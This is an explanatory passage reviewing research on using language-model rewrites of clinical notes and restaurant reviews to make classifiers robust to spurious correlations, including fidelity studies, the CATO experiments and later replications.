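The licence for the hospital data does not allow real notes to appear in a paper, so Feder and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a discharge summary and then rewrite it as a doctor with a different style would. The original summary describes a 58-year-old man with a history of hypertension who arrived with three days of fever, cough and shortness of breath. A chest X-ray showed infiltrates in both lungs, and the hospital admitted him for pneumonia.

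The rewrite describes the patient as "a middle-aged man" with a fever and a cough. It keeps the pneumonia diagnosis and the three discharge medications with their doses, but omits the hypertension and the X-ray finding. None of the medications treats high blood pressure, so nothing in the text indicates that he has it. The rewrite would be a sound training example for a classifier that detects pneumonia, but for one that detects hypertension, the text would contain no evidence for the label.

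If a terse doctor would have left out the hypertension, a rewrite that omits it would be a faithful counterfactual, but it would still break Lemma 1's requirement that $X^*$ be recoverable from the note.

In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the same sample note. Their rewrite kept the hypertension and the X-ray finding, but it listed only one of the three discharge medications and described the fever as "high" and the cough as "persistent". They then had small language models rewrite 300 notes, with an instruction to change only the writing style. They label this baseline CATO, but they describe no matched examples, so it tests only part of version B. For every 100 medical terms in the originals, the rewrites kept 47 and added 62 new ones. Another of their tables gives 62 kept and 77 added for what appears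 to be the same test, so the figures are rough.

Many of the lost terms had only been replaced by synonyms. When Cho and colleagues compared medical concepts instead of words, the style instruction kept 72 percent of the concepts and added 38 percent. Their own method uses a small medical model to list the terms in a note, then tells the language model to preserve them. It kept 73 percent of the concepts but added only 26 percent.

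Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. They used three language models, Llama 3.1, Mistral 0.3 and Qwen 2.5, to paraphrase 4.6 million notes from MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV. The models are relatively small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters each. The prompt asked for a diverse paraphrase in high-quality clinical English. The models received no auxiliary data, matched examples or target style, so this is general rephrasing rather than CATO.

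To check the rewrites for factual accuracy, they used Gemini 2.5 to break 25 original notes and their rewrites into single statements. Precision is the percentage of statements in the rewrite that the original supports, and recall is the percentage of statements in the original that the rewrite preserves. They ran this check on two of the three models. For the five notes with more than 2,000 words, they also tried rewriting in chunks of about 150 words.

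| Model | Notes | Rewritten | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | all 25 | whole | 90.3 | 58.7 |
| Llama | 5 long | whole | 90.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama | 5 long | in chunks | 86.8 | 79.4 |
| Mistral | all 25 | whole | 97.2 | 81.2 |
| Mistral | 5 long | whole | 95.9 | 71.9 |
| Mistral | 5 long | in chunks | 93.8 | 77.9 |

Omissions were far more common than unsupported statements. Processing the notes in chunks reduced omissions, especially for Llama, but made unsupported statements somewhat more frequent, partly because the model lacked the rest of the note and filled in plausible context. Five notes are too few for exact figures, and another language model judged the output.

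Liu and colleagues found a similar result in a larger test. They trained classifiers to assign ICD-10 codes, the detailed diagnosis and procedure codes that hospitals record, to discharge summaries. There were almost 8,000 codes. Classifiers trained and tested on the original notes reached an F1 score of 56.4. With notes that language models had rewritten whole, the score fell to 45.8 for Llama, 52.2 for Mistral and 45.2 for Qwen. Rewriting the notes in chunks raised these scores to 53.9, 54.9 and 51.9. The effect of lost detail depended on the label, since predictions of death in hospital, readmission and broad billing group were about as accurate with rewritten notes as with originals.

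Some of the errors were misreadings. One rewrite reported a blood-pressure value of 142 as a respiration rate in breaths a minute. Another turned a probable finding on a brain scan into a confirmed one. Newer models also make statements sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) followed texts through repeated rewriting by Claude 4.5 and gpt-5.4-nano and found that once a text had become more certain than its source, it rarely changed back. Such a rewrite could change "possible pneumonia" in a clinical note to "pneumonia", and a classifier trained on it could learn from the error.

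Feder and colleagues respond to such concerns in their appendix. They checked rewrites by hand and found the quality satisfactory. They mainly argue that bias in the generated text does harm only if it makes the classifier generalise worse, which they measure directly in their experiments. They add that the original training data are biased too, so one has to weigh the risks of rewriting against those of the alternatives.

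Liu and colleagues' results give this reply some support. When they added Mistral's chunk-by-chunk rewrites to the original training notes, the F1 score on real test notes rose from 56.4 to 57.0, and the score for 391 rare codes rose from 3.6 to 10.4. Imperfect rewrites can evidently help a classifier. But the test notes came from the same source as the training notes, so the gain does not show that the classifier relied less on style. A good result for one label is also weak evidence for another, as the sample note shows with pneumonia and hypertension.

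### Correcting for unintended changes

In later work, Feder and co-authors expect unintended changes and adjust for them. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how a feature of a text affects its readers, rather than train classifiers to ignore that feature. For example, they test whether insults make a comment at a council meeting seem less civil. They generate texts by steering, which strengthens one feature inside a language model while it writes, and state that the results "are not true counterfactuals".

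One of their examples shows why. A resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers, and the language model replies as a council member. Without steering, the reply supports the ban. With mild steering towards insults, it is still polite but argues against the ban, and with strong steering it insults the resident. A reader who dislikes the last reply may object to its tone or to its position.

The usual remedy is to compare replies that differ in tone but have similar embeddings. However, a good embedding also reflects tone, so an insulting reply and a polite one never have matching embeddings. This is a failure of overlap, as when a caregiver has never seen a certain kind of patient. To get around it, Feldman and colleagues subtract from each number in the embedding the part that tone predicts. If one number averages 5 in insulting replies and 1 in polite ones, an insulting reply with a 6 and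 a polite reply with a 2 both become 1, so they can be compared.

They prove that the remaining error in the estimated effect is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ limits how much the unintended features still differ between the two groups after the adjustment, and $L$ is how strongly those features can affect the outcome. However, the adjustment may remove too much. If insulting replies nearly always oppose the ban, subtracting the averages also erases the difference in position from the embeddings. The comparison can then no longer account for that difference, so $\delta$ stays large.

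Feldman and colleagues tested the correction on steered texts with simulated reader responses, in which the true average effect was 5. For features that responded well to steering, estimates that used the full embeddings were off by about 4 on average. The correction reduced the error to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on the language model. Dropping the direction in which the embeddings varied most instead gave errors of 1.0 to 1.2. For features that responded poorly, the number-by-number correction sometimes failed, with an average error of 379 for one language model, while the simpler method's error stayed near 1.

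The simulation also favoured the correction because Feldman and colleagues computed the simulated responses from the corrected embeddings. Anything the correction had removed could not affect the simulated readers, whereas real readers of the leaf-blower replies would still react to the change of position.

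## What the experiments found

Only experiments can show how good counterfactual texts have to be, because the proved bounds are too loose. Feder and colleagues used three kinds of data. For simulated data, they could compute the exact counterfactuals. For restaurant reviews, they created the spurious correlation by choosing which reviews to keep. For clinical notes, they trained on one hospital's data and tested on other collections, where far more may differ than which caregiver sees which patient.

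### Simulated data

A simulated example consists of 310 numbers, a label with two possible values and an attribute with eight. Ten of the numbers depend only on the label and play the part of $X^*$, while the other 300 depend only on the attribute. Feder and colleagues chose the settings so that ordinary training would rely on the 300 spurious numbers. To produce an exact counterfactual, they replace the average for one attribute value with the average for another. To imitate poor rewriting, they made this shift incomplete:

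$$\hat x_{\text{spu},i}(c) = x_{\text{spu},i} + \xi_i\,(\mu_c - \mu_{c_i}).$$

Here $x_{\text{spu},i}$ stands for the spurious numbers of example $i$, $\mu_c$ for their average under attribute value $c$, and $\xi_i$ for a random factor centred on $\lambda$. Suppose one of the numbers averages 1 for the original caregiver and −1 for the new one. An exact counterfactual moves it from 1 to −1, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ it typically moves only to 0.6. The experiments tested $\lambda$ values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and even at 0.4 the counterfactuals kept more than half of the original style.

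The classifiers were trained on 600 examples and tested on data from the unconfounded distribution. Incomplete shifts reduced accuracy most when the attribute and the label were strongly correlated. Even then, augmentation with $\lambda = 0.2$ was generally more accurate than reweighting or ordinary training.

More data reversed this result in another simulation, where the attribute carried about 0.74 bits of information about the label. If the labels are equally common and the attribute's values equally informative, that is enough to guess the label correctly about 96 percent of the time. As the training set grew towards 2,000 examples, augmentation levelled off while reweighting kept improving and overtook augmentation with $\lambda = 0.2$, as the bounds predict. Every method stayed well below the ideal classifier, which used only the ten reliable numbers and scored 93.4 percent. The best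 result was 84.9 percent, from augmentation with $\lambda = 0.3$ and 1,999 examples.

The only error in these counterfactuals is that they keep too much of the original style. The shift never alters the ten numbers that contain the information about the label, whereas a language model that omits a patient's hypertension alters the evidence for a diagnosis. The simulation is therefore good evidence that augmentation still helps when some of the original style remains, but it does not test whether augmentation helps when facts are lost or invented.

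### Restaurant reviews

The review experiment used CEBaB, a dataset of short OpenTable reviews that Feder had helped to build. Reviewers rated the food, service, noise, ambiance and the restaurant overall, and annotators recorded what each review conveyed about these aspects. Feder and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on word counts from 1,000 reviews and tested it on another 755. It predicted whether the overall rating was at least three out of five, and was much simpler than the models in the clinical experiments.

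The attribute was whether a review gave an opinion of the food, good or bad, which the researchers used as a sign of how much detail the reviewer gives. They then dropped reviews until this attribute had a correlation of 0.72 with the label. If half of the reviews were favourable and half gave an opinion of the food, the attribute and the label would match in 86 percent of reviews. A classifier could then do well by using words about food, whatever the reviewer thought of the restaurant.

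The experiments compared version B of CATO with reweighting and two simpler kinds of augmentation with GPT-4. Naive augmentation rewrote a review in the style of another chosen at random. Conditional augmentation used two reviews with all the same ratings but, unlike CATO, did not require them to differ in whether they mentioned food.

| Method | Reviews added | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, induced correlation |
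|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 85 | 64 |
| Reweighting | 0 | 84 | 68 |
| Naive augmentation | 1,000 | 80 | 62 |
| Conditional augmentation | 926 | 84 | 70 |
| CATO, version B | 2,537 | 84 | 75 |

CATO recovered 11 of the 21 points that the ordinary classifier lost. With 755 test reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so this gain is clearly more than chance. CATO's five-point lead over conditional augmentation is probably real, but the two-point difference between conditional augmentation and reweighting may be chance. Dropping reviews may have left fewer for testing, which would make all these figures less certain.

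Conditional augmentation raised accuracy from 64 to 70 percent under the induced correlation, although Feder and colleagues write that it adds no new data in effect and so does not improve performance. Their claim is true for the original reviews. Some matched pairs presumably differed in whether they mentioned food, so some of the rewrites would have changed that attribute by chance. CATO's five-point lead over conditional augmentation, rather than its 11-point lead over no correction, is therefore the fairest measure of what its deliberate choice of pairs adds.

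Even those five points are hard to interpret, because CATO added almost three times as many reviews. More text alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since CATO's extra reviews did not help on the original data and naive augmentation hurt performance. But a classifier that counts words may benefit more from extra examples when its training data are skewed. Ruling this out would require rerunning the experiment with a random 926 of CATO's 2,537 rewrites.

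The rewrites may also have given the classifier extra information about the label. If a reviewer rated the food highly but wrote only about the service, a good counterfactual adds praise for the food. Food ratings probably correlate with overall ratings, so the added sentence would teach the classifier more words that indicate a good review. This is a legitimate use of auxiliary data, but it would raise accuracy even if the classifier relied on mentions of food as much as before.

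It is also uncertain how often the rewrites changed the attribute at all, because Feder and colleagues do not report how many gained or lost a mention of food. In the printed prompt, they asked GPT-4 for a review with a different rating, not a different mention of food. It is unclear from the appendix whether they used this prompt for CATO, conditional augmentation or both.

### Clinical notes

The clinical classifiers learned from MIMIC-III, which contains more than two million notes on 38,597 adult patients from 2001 to 2012. They were versions of PubMED BERT, a language model pretrained on about 14 million biomedical abstracts and small by current standards. Feder and colleagues tested them on three tasks:

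- Condition prediction means finding the medical conditions that a note mentions. The test notes came from a 2010 competition run by i2b2, a research programme that released anonymised clinical notes.
- Note segmentation means recognising the sections of a note without their headings, which vary between hospitals. The test notes were private.
- Demographic trait detection means finding private details that remain after the removal of names, dates, addresses and similar identifiers. The test notes came from i2b2's 2006 competition.

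Besides reweighting and naive augmentation, the baselines included three methods that change the training objective. MMD combines reweighting with Makar and colleagues' penalty on internal representations. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn a representation for which the same classifier is best in every group of training examples. GroupDRO minimises error on the group where the classifier does worst.

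On condition prediction, version A of CATO raised out-of-distribution (OOD) precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 over the uncorrected classifier. Precision is the share of the classifier's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of true items it finds. Reweighting, MMD, IRM and GroupDRO helped, but less than CATO. Naive augmentation helped least, although it was the only method that improved results on MIMIC-III itself.

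CATO also did best on the private notes in the segmentation task, and naive augmentation did worst. Feder and colleagues show these results in a bar chart without exact scores. They describe CATO's improvement as substantial. They found no improvement on MIMIC-III, where ignoring the correlation would not help a classifier because the correlation still holds.

The appendix gives full figures for demographic traits, averaged over five runs. F1 combines precision and recall in a single score.

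| Method | F1 on MIMIC-III | OOD precision | OOD recall | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.34 | 53.32 | 90.10 | 66.92 |
| Reweighting | 79.92 | 56.75 | 91.38 | 70.02 |
| Reweighting and MMD | 79.75 | 56.19 | 91.49 | 69.62 |
| Naive augmentation | 80.39 | 52.90 | 89.58 | 66.52 |
| Causal augmentation | 79.73 | 59.76 | 90.16 | 71.88 |

Causal augmentation raised out-of-distribution F1 by five points, almost entirely by improving precision. Of every 100 details the classifier flagged, about 60 were correct, up from 53. Reweighting alone raised F1 by three points. Augmentation's 1.9-point advantage over reweighting is small, and the table does not show how much results varied across the five runs.

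The uncorrected classifier's precision fell from 81 percent on MIMIC-III to 53 percent on the i2b2 notes, but its recall rose from 78 to 90 percent. If unfamiliar writing styles were the only problem, recall would probably have fallen too. The two collections may also differ in how often private details occur or in what annotators counted as private, and changing the caregiver's style would not correct for those differences.

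### How new the test hospitals were

Feder and colleagues describe the i2b2 notes as coming from held-out hospitals. According to their appendix, the 2010 notes came from Partners HealthCare, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The official list, n2c2's *Data Sets*, has Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in place of Veterans Affairs. The MIMIC-III training notes also come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so part of this test set is from the training hospital.

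The size of the overlap depends on the version of the data. *Semantic Modeling for Exposomics with Exploratory Evaluation in Clinical Context* used 73 Beth Israel discharge summaries from the 2010 collection, so the overlap is more than a few notes. The original competition had 826 annotated notes, the figure that Feder and colleagues give. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* describes the version available to later researchers, which omits the Pittsburgh notes and has 426. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for n2c2 2010 Concepts, Assertions, and Relations*, only the Beth Israel and Partners notes remain. If the 2023 experiment used this version, Partners was the only new source.

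Some test notes may have been in the training data. A 2011 competition reused notes from the 2010 collection, and n2c2 said its Beth Israel data came from MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III. Nobody appears to have checked whether the training and test notes overlap.

This overlap weakens the claim that the classifiers were tested on an unseen hospital more than it weakens the comparison between methods. All the classifiers were trained on MIMIC-III, and any caregivers who appear in both the training and test data should mainly help classifiers that rely on writing style. The overlap may therefore have made CATO's advantage look smaller than it would be at a new hospital. Separate scores for Beth Israel and the other hospitals would show whether this happened.

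The 2006 notes are a cleaner test, although the appendix wrongly describes them as 694 discharge summaries from a competition on obesity. n2c2 lists the 2006 competition as one on removing identifying details and detecting smoking status, with 889 summaries, and dates the obesity competition to 2008. Notes prepared for removing identifying details suit a test about private information, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the choice of data. *Semantic Modeling for Exposomics with Exploratory Evaluation in Clinical Context* identifies the 889 summaries as Partners notes, so they are new to a classifier trained on notes from Beth Israel. Feder and colleagues report that causal augmentation produced smaller gains on this task than on the other two.

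### What explains the clinical gains

Even a completely new hospital does not test the theory directly, because its caregivers, note templates and patients differ, not just how it assigns patients to caregivers. A closer test would hold out MIMIC-III notes in which the usual pairing of caregivers and conditions is reversed. The simulation and the review experiment test this kind of change, but none of the clinical experiments does. The clinical gains are therefore useful evidence that the method can work where its guarantee doesn't apply, but not evidence that it works for the reason the theory gives.

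One alternative explanation is that any varied set of extra examples makes a classifier more robust. The comparison with naive augmentation does not settle this, because naive augmentation does not match patients and also adds text written by a language model rather than shifted embeddings. Either difference could explain version A's better results. A more informative baseline would also shift embeddings but take each change from a randomly chosen patient. If that worked as well as CATO, matching would not be the source of the gain.

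It is also unclear how version A fits these tasks. It estimates one embedding for a whole discharge summary, but finding conditions, sections or private details requires labels for passages within a note. Feder and colleagues do not explain how they turned the shifted embeddings into training examples with such labels. The method in the table of demographic results is labelled only "Causal Aug.", which does not identify the version of CATO used.

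Feder and his coauthors also write that tests with several language models confirmed their findings. The appendix adds BioBERT, Sentence-BERT and GPT-3, but as uncorrected classifiers, not as models that rewrite notes. Their out-of-distribution F1 scores of 64 to 67 show that changing the classifier did not solve the problem. These tests do not show how much the benefit of augmentation depends on which model rewrites the notes.

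### Later tests

There appears to be no published direct replication of the 2023 experiments and no public code. Other researchers have continued to use language models against spurious correlations, often by changing the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds two-word phrases closely tied to one label in natural language inference. A language model then edits the premise so that the same phrase also appears with another label, and several models check the result. *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into simple statements, changes those that carry a bias, and has a language model write a new text from them. It reports better accuracy in-distribution and out-of-distribution, but also evidence that texts generated for one classifier may not help another.

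The closest later test of Feder's approach is by Cho and colleagues, who also trained classifiers on notes produced by their style-only version of CATO ("style rewrites") and by their own term-preserving method ("guided rewrites"). They used one classifier based on Qwen-3 and one based on BERT to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital and length of stay. The table gives percent accuracy for readmission and death, and typical error in days for length of stay. "Plain rephrasing" means prompting the model to rephrase a note without changing medical information.

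| Classifier | Added notes | Readmission | Death | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | none | 52.6 | 91.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-3 | plain rephrasing | 52.0 | 90.7 | 16.4 |
| Qwen-3 | style rewrites | 55.2 | 91.0 | 18.7 |
| Qwen-3 | guided rewrites | 59.9 | 91.7 | 15.6 |
| BERT | none | 72.1 | 89.7 | 15.4 |
| BERT | plain rephrasing | 73.6 | 91.6 | 13.6 |
| BERT | style rewrites | 73.0 | 92.3 | 13.5 |
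| BERT | guided rewrites | 75.7 | 92.9 | 13.1 |

Style rewrites helped BERT on all three tasks, but plain rephrasing helped it about as much, so the instruction to change the style added little. Qwen-3's results were mixed, with changes on all three tasks within the reported standard errors. Guided rewrites did best throughout, which suggests that preserving the medical content matters more for these predictions than targeting the style.

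The comparison is only a partial test of CATO. It leaves out matching, and the original labels may not fit the rewritten notes because readmission and length of stay can depend on the caregiver's decisions. The training and test notes also both came from one hospital's data, MIMIC-III, so the results cannot show that guided rewriting helps when hospitals differ, although Cho and colleagues cite them for that claim.
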